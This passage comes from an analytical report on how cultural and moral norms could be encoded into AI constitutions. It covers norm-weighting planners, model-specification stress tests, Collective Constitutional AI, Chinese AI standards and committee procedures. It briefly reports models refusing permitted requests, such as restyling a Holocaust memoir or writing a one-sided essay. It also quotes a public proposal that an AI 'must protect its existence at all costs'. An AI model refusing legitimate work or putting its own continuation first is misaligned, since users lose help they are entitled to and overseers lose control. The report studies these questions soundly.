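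violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. The robot therefore suspends the least weighty norms it can, for the shortest possible time.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner in a simulation of a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting someone who is talking, 200 to avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 to preventing injury to a human. When the robot met a puddle that could damage it, it waited three steps for the water to evaporate, for a penalty of about 3 instead of the 200 for damaging itself.

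Broken glass was more urgent. Leaving it for even one step would have carried a penalty of at least 5,001, because the person had a one-in-eight chance of walking in, so the robot vacuumed it up and accepted the damage. In another scenario, the robot could warn the person, who was on the phone. Interrupting the call and then leaving the glass on the floor for good carried a penalty of about 104, which was less than 200, so the robot did that.

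These are sensible choices, but the weights also have consequences that Kasenberg and Scheutz may not have intended. Since 200 is 0.5% of 40,000, the robot would accept a risk of just under one in 200 of injuring someone to avoid damage to itself. The discount factor in the simulation was 0.99, so a room that stays dirty forever adds up to a penalty of 100. If the factor had been 0.999, the penalty would have been 1,000, and the robot would have vacuumed up the glass after warning the person, or instead of warning them. A setting that looks purely technical would have changed which norm the robot broke. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

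The planner also slows down quickly as norms are added. Each norm doubles the number of combinations of kept and suspended norms, so ten norms give 1,024 and thirty give over a billion. This may be manageable for a care robot with a few norms for each task. A system with a whole society's code would first have to pick out the few norms relevant to the case, which Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest as a topic for research.

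### Selecting compatible norms in advance

People writing a code could instead try to remove conflicts before anyone uses it. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for policymakers to choose the best set of norms to enact from a list of candidates. Each norm obliges, permits or prohibits an action under stated conditions. The method also requires information about which norms are incompatible and which are more general versions of others.

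The running example is a game in which agents find rubbish in their path. One candidate norm permits them to kick it out of the way, a second requires them to clean it up, and a third requires them to clean up all the rubbish they see. The first norm is incompatible with the other two, and the third makes the second redundant, so the policymaker can enact only one of the three.

To choose, the policymaker needs to judge the actions by the society's values. For each value, one number between −1 and 1 represents how praiseworthy it is to perform an action, and another represents how praiseworthy it is not to. An obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip, and a prohibition promotes it if the reverse is true. A permission promotes it if the action is good to perform. The objective is then:

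- **Maximise:** the alignment of the selected norms with the society's values.
- **Subject to:** no two selected norms are incompatible, and none makes another redundant.

Ordinary optimisation software can find the answer, and Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with the European Values Study, a large survey. The method is reasonable for a government choosing regulations. But if a code is meant to represent a society whose members hold both conflicting norms, leaving one out makes the code inaccurate.

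The method also works better for norms that always conflict than for norms that conflict only sometimes. "Avoid direct criticism" and "make dangers known" are compatible whenever a hint is enough to warn someone. If the compilers mark them as incompatible, the code loses one of them, and if they don't, the conflict over the scaffold remains. They could narrow the conditions of each norm until the two never apply together, but then they would have resolved the conflict themselves before running the software.

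When two norms conflict, legal codes usually keep both. Hansson, in *The Varieties of Permission*, imagines a country whose law lets employers hire and fire as they please. Its parliament then adds a right not to suffer discrimination. Nobody has to delete the older rule. People deal with the conflict each time it comes up, and either rule may prevail, depending on the circumstances. By contrast, Hansson says, someone who thought La Paz was the capital of Bolivia and then accepts that it is Sucre gives up the old belief at once. He is less certain that moral norms work like laws, but the Tswana disputes that Comaroff and Roberts recorded suggest that some do. In one, a chief fined a headman for asking for a gift but did not abolish the norm that headmen may expect tribute.

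### The colleague's dangerous error in numbers

All methods that weigh norms need numbers, and an invented example can show how much the result depends on them. In this example, breaking the norm against direct criticism carries a penalty of 2, and leaving the dangerous error uncorrected carries a penalty of 5. The colleague will understand a hint with probability *p*, and if he misses it, the error stays in the plan. The last two columns give the penalties when *p* is 0.5.

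| Act | Expected cost | If criticism costs 2 | If criticism costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak directly | cost of criticism | 2 | 4 |
| Hint | 5(1 − *p*) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Say nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Hinting is better than speaking directly when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 2, which means when *p* is above 0.6. If criticism costs 4, the threshold falls to 0.2. So when the colleague has an even chance of understanding the hint, the person should speak directly on the first assumption and hint on the second. In general, where criticism costs *c* and the uncorrected error costs *d*, hinting wins when:

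*p* > 1 − *c* ÷ *d*

The recorded norm, "People generally avoid directly criticising others", contains neither a 2 nor a 4. They wouldn't come from the numbers in Malle and colleagues' notation either, because those measure how firmly a community demands an act in a given context. Everyone in a care home may insist that staff knock, yet think knocking matters far less than helping a resident who has fallen.

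Compilers could ask people in Thailand to compare cases and estimate weights from their answers. They might find that both numbers are right, 2 for a private conversation and 4 for a meeting with a client present. They might also find that people disagree, and then somebody has to decide whose weights count. The probability *p* is a fact about the colleague, not a norm. A Thai colleague who is used to indirect feedback may catch a hint that a foreigner would miss, so the same norms and weights can lead to different advice depending on the listener.

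The table also leaves out the option of hinting, checking whether the colleague has understood, and speaking directly only if he hasn't. The expected penalty is 2(1 − *p*) or 4(1 − *p*), depending on the assumption, which at *p* = 0.5 comes to 1 or 2. If there is time to check, this is lower than the penalty for any act in the table under either assumption.

### A stress test of developers' documents

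Developers of language models seldom write down how much weight each principle should carry. Their constitutions, which some companies call model specifications, leave much of the weighing to training and the model's interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examines what models do when principles conflict.

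The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests in which an answer had to trade one value against the other. In one, a user wants a paragraph that promises a company's board a 50% saving on IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also had each request rewritten so that the user leaned towards one of the two values. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, of which they identified more than 300,000 as different enough from one another to draw different behaviour from the models.

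Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged strongly in more than 70,000.

These counts don't show how often principles conflict in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to force a choice. They also don't show a fault in any particular document, since the companies train their models differently. A further, more informative test used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification, the only detailed one available at the time. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with the specification. In the table, an answer passed if most judges found it compliant, and failed if most found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

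| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five answers passed (%) | All five answers failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3 | 3.6 |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9 | 5.1 |

Zhang and colleagues found cases where five very different answers all broke the specification, so there may be no answer that complies. The specification required models to assume users have good intentions and to avoid certain harms. When a user asked for information that could serve either research or a dangerous purpose, providing it risked breaking the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule about good intentions.

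But in about 95% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one of the five answers passed. Outright contradictions were therefore much rarer than divergent answers. Some of the apparent contradictions may have had a good answer that none of the five models gave.

The judges often disagreed about what the document required. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. The judges agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% if they had flagged answers at random at these rates. Zhang and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means the judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree.

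In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini judged that the refusal complied with the specification, which lets a model politely push back on requests that are against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not comply, because the specification also lets users have their own material transformed. Each judge correctly read the rule it applied, but the specification gave neither rule clear priority.

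Where the scenarios left a choice open, models from different companies tended to choose differently. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. If a local code leaves a conflict between its norms unresolved, a model would probably resolve it according to its developer's defaults, which the code was supposed to replace.

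### What carries over to a culture's code

All these models are now out of date, and the study covers one company's document, so its percentages are of little use for judging a code of Thai norms. The method is more useful. CultureLens has about 120 records for each country, which makes over 7,000 pairs of norms, too many for compilers to think through one by one. They could have one model write situations for each pair, have several others respond using the code, and find the situations where the answers diverge. Local people would then need to review only those.

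Looking only at situations on which models disagree would miss conflicts that all the models resolve the same way. In the stress test, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that these refusals broke the specification's rules about presenting any point of view. Compilers should therefore also have people review some situations on which the models agree.

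Resolving a conflict between norms is harder for the compilers of a culture's code than for a company. OpenAI can write into its specification that caution has priority over good faith, because the document states what OpenAI wants. If the compilers of a Thai code write that safety has priority over courtesy, they are making a claim about how people in Thailand judge such cases. Unless they have evidence for that claim, the code becomes clearer but less accurate.

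A model may also fail to apply a priority that the code states. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, and turned each model's answers into a ranking. They then put that ranking in the model's prompt while it chose between two actions in a series of moral dilemmas. Adding the ranking seldom brought the model's choices closer to it, and often moved them further away. *Mind the Gap* cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which a similar technique improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

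These results are evidence against giving a model one long ranking of abstract values, but weaker evidence against a priority for a particular pair of norms, such as "if an error could injure someone, make sure the colleague understands it, even if this embarrasses him." That sentence is close to the single stated norms that the models followed well in Arif and colleagues' experiment. There was also some reason for the models not to follow a fixed ranking. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed models to answer "depends" or "equal", the models did so in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. Most people would probably answer the same way if asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.

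### Conflicts that better drafting removes

Some conflicts exist only because the writers of a code didn't think of a case. The care home's rule about knocking conflicts with a rule to go at once to a resident who has fallen. Presumably everyone who accepts both rules would want the robot to enter without knocking, so the writers can add that exception without taking sides in a moral disagreement.

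Changing the order of acts can have the same effect. An entry might read: "Raise errors indirectly first. If the person doesn't respond and somebody could get hurt, tell him plainly in private." This would resolve most cases like the scaffold, and it matches the least bad option in the calculation. A code can also take account of people's roles. A junior employee in the Thai office might satisfy both norms by taking the problem to someone senior enough to raise it. Other conflicts disappear when the compilers understand the norms better, as Comaroff and Roberts found when they worked out what the Kgatla mean by "looking after" a family.

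Compilers can test whether better drafting would resolve a conflict between two norms by describing the case to people who hold both. If nearly all of them give the same answer for similar reasons, the compilers can add what the code was missing, since people already agree on it. If people still disagree once they know all the facts and understand the wording, any sentence the compilers add will favour one side.

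### Conflicts that need a moral choice

Strasser and colleagues recall the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who felt obliged both to support the French army against Nazi Germany and to stay at home with his ill mother. Both obligations were clear to him, and defining them more precisely would not have let him fulfil both.

Malle's robot nurse is in a similar position when its patient begs for morphine and no doctor is available to approve it. The norms "relieve patients' pain" and "give no drug without approval" both apply as their writers intended. The hospital could add "If no doctor is available, wait", which would remove the robot's conflict but leave the patient in pain. That addition would put control over drugs ahead of pain relief, even though it looks like a clarification. Judges would also agree more often about whether the robot had complied, but the higher kappa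 would not be evidence that the hospital had made the right choice.

Giving one norm priority, even justifiably, doesn't cancel the other. Goble points out that even when a conflict has a clear resolution, the person facing it still ought to do each of the competing things. A robot that waits for approval should therefore keep trying to reach a doctor and do whatever else it can for the patient's pain. Goble also distinguishes resolving a conflict from escaping it by changing the circumstances, as Ada could by resigning from her committee. A hospital could escape many of its conflicts about morphine by always having a second doctor on call, which would help patients more than any wording of the code would.

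IEEE recommends that a system document how it resolves conflicts and make this record available to users, the community and outside evaluators. It also recommends that a system that detects a conflict consult representatives of the community, such as elected officials or randomly selected members. Such consultation could work for revising a code, but not at a patient's bedside at night. An assistant that answers in text can at least explain what each norm would require and say that the code gives neither priority, so the user knows that the decision is hers. The robot nurse has to do more than explain the conflict, because waiting for guidance already means following one norm and breaking the other. Whoever writes its code has to specify what it does while it waits.

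## Who settles disagreement within the culture and revises the code

A hospital has managers who can decide whether its robot nurse waits for a doctor, and a family that objects knows whom to complain to. Nobody has that role for a whole culture, so the people who want a national code need a procedure for deciding what goes into it and for revising it when opinion or circumstances change. They could hold a vote, leave the decision to the government, or set up a body that decides and records who disagreed.

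### A vote on rules for a chatbot

In 2023, 1,002 American adults helped Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project pick rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that no constitution could fulfil, which left 275 statements.

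The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in a pilot had submitted off-topic statements. This suits a chatbot's rules, but a code of a society's moral norms has to cover people who have never heard of chatbots. The organisers also asked how AI should behave, rather than how Americans judge one another's conduct. Participants said, for example, that an AI system should not say racist things.

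To find statements that different kinds of people supported, Polis sorted the participants into groups by their voting patterns. It found two groups. Each statement then got a score called group-aware consensus:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Here *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. If there are more groups, the formula also multiplies by each of their probabilities. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. In the invented cases below, group A has two-thirds of the participants.

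| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Consensus | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 99% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 | No |

The second statement has more supporters but fails, because 30% of the smaller group didn't agree with it. The scoring gives some protection to minorities, but only to those whose votes form a distinct group. A religious community with 2% of the participants would probably be counted as part of one of the two large groups. The result also depends on the number of groups. With three groups and 86% agreement in each, the first statement would score 0.64 and fail the cut-off.

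The researchers set the cut-off at the public's 95 most widely supported ideas for mainly practical, not democratic, reasons. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they wanted the two documents to be about equally long and the training more likely to work. Huang and colleagues are open about such choices, and they acknowledge that rewording people's statements as instructions to a model could make the result less representative.

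### What the vote left out

The public constitution leaves out the main disagreement between the groups. One statement was that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the organisers dropped both, according to Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*. Someone who reads only the constitution can't tell that Americans disagreed about this, or whether anyone raised it.

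Most statements were less divisive. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points, which would be a split of roughly 87 to 13 if nobody had passed. But people can easily agree that a chatbot should be respectful. A code is most needed where people must choose between things they all value, and Huang and colleagues say they left those trade-offs to the model.

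He and colleagues found that some conflicts remained after the filtering. For example, the principle of being as helpful to the user as possible often conflicts with rules about safety. They also point out that records of legislative debates can help a court interpret an unclear law, but constitutions for AI models have no such record. Moderating participants' proposals is also difficult, because organisers have no reliable way to distinguish a troll from someone with a sincere but unpopular view. One participant proposed, for instance, that "The AI must protect its existence at all costs".

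Even removing duplicates affected the outcome. Constitutional AI training picks principles at random, so an idea that appears six times has more influence than one that appears once. The organisers merged similar statements to avoid giving an idea extra weight by accident. Anthropic notes that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that the team was not sure it had made the right choice.

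### The model trained on the public's rules

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, which its constitution emphasised more than Anthropic's did. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

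Human raters found the models about equally helpful. When they compared the models on harm, the scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means that raters preferred one model about 53% of the time. The paper calls this difference only just significant, but it labels the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

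None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. The training may also have neglected some of the public's principles, because the researchers used the same practice requests for both models, and some of the principles were probably irrelevant to those requests. The project showed that a company can turn public votes into a trained model whose behaviour differs in some of the expected ways, but it is weaker evidence that the voters got the behaviour they voted for.

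### A standard written by the state

In China the state decides. Its Interim Measures for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of ideals that includes harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. Words like "harmony" are too vague for testing a chatbot's answers, so the authorities also publish more concrete requirements. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It covers lists of keywords, a bank of test questions and a bank of questions that a service should refuse to answer. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document sets the requirements for the security assessment in the Interim Measures.

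A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and that it supports their registration and testing. A summary by Tech Jack Solutions gives minimums of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, and lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

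Fixed test questions give a developer something definite to check, which the American project lacked. But passing shows that a service meets the state's requirements, and is little evidence of how people in China judge one another. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft companion standard on training data includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule in its definition of safety. This doesn't show that most Chinese people think such criticism is morally wrong, and censorship makes it harder to find out whether they do.

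Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that TC260 published a draft of its 2024 document for public comment. Public comment can improve a rule, but it doesn't put the objections into the final text. Like the American constitution, a state standard is therefore an incomplete record of a culture's norms, because it leaves out the losing side's view.

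### Keeping the minority's wording

The Danish proposal for living constitutions is designed to fill this gap. Beltoft and colleagues want a constitution that can change over time and can also represent people who disagree at any one time. They think these aims are connected, since today's lasting disagreement is often the start of tomorrow's revision. Under their proposal, each provision has one of three statuses:

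- **Settled:** deliberation has produced a text to which nobody has a material objection. Most provisions should be settled. Those based on human rights are settled from the start, which gives the constitution a floor like the one IEEE recommends.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after deliberation, and their views vary with their social position. The text contains a main wording and at least one minority wording of equal standing, with a note of who proposed each and why.
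- **Underdetermined:** the drafters deliberately leave the matter open. Their main example is a model used in several countries with conflicting laws. The constitution can require it to obey whichever law applies, but leaves the details until someone knows where the model will be used.

A deliberative body decides whether a provision has contested status, and any participant can propose that it does. The proposer has to show that the disagreement persists after informed deliberation, that it belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and that it is about values rather than facts that evidence could settle. Beltoft and colleagues put the burden of proof on the proposer so that the body can't use contested status to avoid hard decisions.

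Suppose a Thai code contains the provision "Point out a colleague's errors indirectly", and young engineers in Bangkok want to add "Point them out plainly, but in private." They would first have to discuss it with senior staff and still disagree. They would also have to show that young engineers in general hold this view, not just a few blunt people. And the disagreement would have to be about more than whether colleagues notice hints, because a study could answer that.

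These criteria are reasonable, but each could exclude someone with a good case. Many disagreements are partly about facts and partly about values. The engineers may think that hints often fail and also that embarrassment matters less than their seniors believe, and separating the two would take careful questioning. Requiring a constituency is harder on reformers, since the first person to object to a practice has no group behind her. Somebody also has to decide which groups count. If the body counts a religious community as one constituency, it may treat objections from the women in it as individual complaints.

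Beltoft and colleagues want the body that drafts the main wording to draft the minority wording too. Otherwise, they expect the minority's version to be worse written and so easier to ignore. They add that keeping the minority wording lets the next revision start from an existing text, much as later judges sometimes adopt a dissenting opinion. It also lets an auditor check whether the same group loses every time, which would suggest that another group has captured the process.

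Beltoft and colleagues would leave final decisions to a body with delegated authority, ideally a joint committee of model developers and citizens. Most other citizen input would be consultation that nobody has to act on, which a well-known scale of public participation classes as "tokenism". They concede that whoever designs the committee is already making choices that no democratic process has authorised. Every constitution has this problem at its founding, and they ask only that the designers be honest about who gave them the job.

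### What a model does with a contested provision

Beltoft and colleagues describe several options. A model could present all the reasonable positions. It could follow the main wording by default and use a minority wording where that fits. It could also refer the decision to a person, which they think is often right for high-stakes public services. A general assistant might tell the young engineer what both generations expect, while a Bangkok engineering firm could set its own assistant to recommend plain speech in private.

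The people who train and deploy the model make this choice. That is sensible because a hospital and a chatbot need different behaviour, but it moves part of the decision out of the constitution. If the firm's owner prefers indirect criticism, he can leave the assistant on the default, and the young engineers' advice at work won't reflect the wording they got into the text.

A model that lacks such instructions will still favour one side. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested this with situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with what an individual wants. In one example, a user who values honesty asks whether to publicly correct a coworker where people expect indirect feedback. The researchers took norms from NormAd and a second dataset based on Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o write a plausible conflicting preference for each norm. A model then had to choose between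 following the norm and allowing the preference.

Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen mostly chose the norm, Llama and GPT were the most willing to allow the preference, and OLMo was in between. When both people in a scenario preferred to ignore the norm, most of the models became more permissive, but Mistral still followed it almost every time. These were mostly small models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini, and they had to pick one of two options, whereas a real assistant could discuss both. Larger models showed similar trends across the scenarios. The differences partly reflect training. After being trained to follow instructions, Llama was much more willing to allow preferences than before, while Mistral and DeepSeek had moved towards the norm.

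The models were also more willing to allow a preference in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and more likely to insist on the norm in most of Asia and the Middle East. Norms may be stricter in some of those places. But a young Thai who wants to speak plainly would get less support from an assistant than an Australian with the same wish, even if the people around her wouldn't mind.

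Borah and colleagues also put the scenarios to people in five countries. Participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations in their own culture. Codes based on profiles written for outsiders may therefore understate disagreement, since people who know a culture from within may see more room for it. The models often matched the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how people's answers were distributed and how uncertain people were. The best correlation was only 0.24, so the models' estimates accounted for about 6% of the variation. Compilers who want to know which provisions are contested will have to ask people, because a model's own uncertainty is a poor guide.

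### Testing the committee in a simulation

Opening a constitution to the public lets in people who want to sabotage it. To see how much sabotage their process could withstand, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and citizens chosen by lottery hold the other 25. The simulation assumes that all the developers are honest, while each citizen is either honest or malevolent. If half the citizens are malevolent, about three-quarters of the committee is therefore still honest.

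Each provision is either harmful or harmless. Over 100 rounds, citizens propose provisions and claim that existing ones are contested, and the committee votes. An honest member judges a proposal correctly 85% of the time, while a malevolent member votes for a harmful one 95% of the time. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the final constitution's provisions are harmless.

When malevolent citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as they made up no more than 55% of citizens. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, that limit rose to 80%. With 60% malevolent citizens proposing harmful provisions, the median constitution was still 98% harmless, but 27% of runs failed. The lottery is held only once, so an unlucky draw affects all 100 rounds.

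The committee's resistance follows largely from the numbers that went in. If *k* of the 50 members are malevolent, a harmful proposal can expect this many votes:

votes = 0.15(50 − *k*) + 0.95*k* = 7.5 + 0.8*k*

The proposal needs 25 votes to pass, so *k* has to reach about 22. If half the citizens are malevolent, *k* is only about 12 or 13, and the proposal gets 17 or 18 votes. The outcome depends on how many seats the honest developers hold. With at least 75% of citizens malevolent and a mixture of both attacks, the median constitution was entirely harmful when developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, 58% harmless when they held half, and entirely harmless when they held three-quarters. But giving developers three-quarters of the seats leaves citizens little power, as Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge, and one reason for writing a national constitution was to stop developers from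 setting the norms.

The formula also assumes that honest members make mistakes independently, so that those who judge correctly outvote those who don't. But honest people often share a blind spot. If everyone on the committee held the same prejudice against poor people, a provision that harmed the poor could pass unanimously even if no member was malevolent.

In the simulation, the committee could deal with 20 items a round, but citizens submitted 20 proposals a round in addition to their claims that provisions were contested. Even with no malevolent citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and about 23% of the harmless proposals had not been added to the constitution. A real committee would need more capacity or stricter limits on submissions.

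However, a simulation of this kind can't show that a committee would recognise harm, because the programmers have already labelled each provision harmful or harmless. In a real dispute about how to treat a divorced wife or a dying patient, people disagree about which provisions are harmful. The simulated citizens also don't belong to groups, so the simulation didn't test the requirement that a disagreement belong to a constituency. The malevolent citizens don't coordinate either, as a political party or a foreign government might.

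### Training a model on one's own constitution

A committee's decisions matter only if somebody trains a model on them. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how Thomson Reuters adapted an open Chinese model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and news work. They call the result "sovereign", meaning that an organisation, rather than a nation, controls its own AI. Part of the training used "custom constitutions" to align the model with the organisation's values.

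The report estimates that the final training run cost less than $450,000 and took three weeks, while the whole project cost about $40 million. The run was mostly meant to improve the model's professional skills, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost of revising a constitution. But they suggest that a government, or even a large professional body, could afford to retrain a model every time a committee changed the constitution's text.

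Whether the retrained model would follow the text is less certain. Chen and colleagues claim substantial progress on ethical alignment, "subject to current limitations of AI alignment more broadly." This progress can be uneven. Snowdon, a version of Qwen they retrained to change its values, rose from 52% to 85% for political neutrality but fell from 96% to 79% in adversarial safety tests. The finished Thomson model did better than Snowdon on both, at 97% and 93%. These benchmarks measure general qualities, not compliance with each provision, so they leave open the same question as the American project did.

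### When conditions change faster than the code

Revision matters more if AI systems influence the values they are supposed to reflect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models this possibility mathematically. Its model is of personal assistants that adapt to individual users, not codes for a culture, but one of its mechanisms is relevant to both.

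Each user in the model has values *V*, and an assistant keeps an estimate *M* of them. *E* stands for the values that would serve the user best in present conditions, which change gradually and sometimes suddenly. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate, and the user's values move towards both that estimate and the values that suit the conditions:

- **Assistant:** new *M* = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)
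- **User:** new *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends. The learning rate λ measures how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and *w* measures how fast the user learns from experience. α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate, though Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength". The assistant pulls the user towards their own past because its estimate is always somewhat out of date.

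If conditions change by a constant amount *v* at each step, and one leaves out exploration and friends, these rules imply that the user's values settle at a fixed distance behind:

lag = (*v* ÷ *w*)(1 + α ÷ λ)

Suppose *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1. Without an assistant, the lag is 0.1. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.2 doubles the lag to 0.2. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, the lag is 1.1, eleven times its value without an assistant. Strong influence is therefore most harmful when the assistant is slow to update. Users may not notice the lag, because in the model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when neither has kept up with the users' circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and conclude that alignment should adapt over time to avoid locking in old values.

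This conclusion assumes that assistants change people's values. Tomašev and colleagues cite some evidence for this. In one experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. These experiments measured changes of opinion over weeks or months, whereas the model is about values over much longer periods. The model also assumes that one set of values suits each group's conditions best, and a society that disagrees about its norms would probably disagree about that too. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no claim about what people ought to value, and that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.

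Unlike the assistants in the model, a cultural code has the same text for everyone and doesn't change between revisions. If people relied on it for advice, it could keep a whole society's norms from changing, whereas each assistant in the model holds back only its own user. Its influence could also be small, since people learn norms from family, work and religion too. The model can't show which would happen, but the colonial codes of customary law are a reason to take the risk seriously.

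Compilers could give each provision a review date, with earlier dates for norms on which the young and the old disagree. When they survey people again, they could compare those who often consult the system with those who seldom do. If the frequent users have kept to the written norm but the others have abandoned it, the compilers shouldn't count the frequent users' answers as new evidence that the code is accurate.
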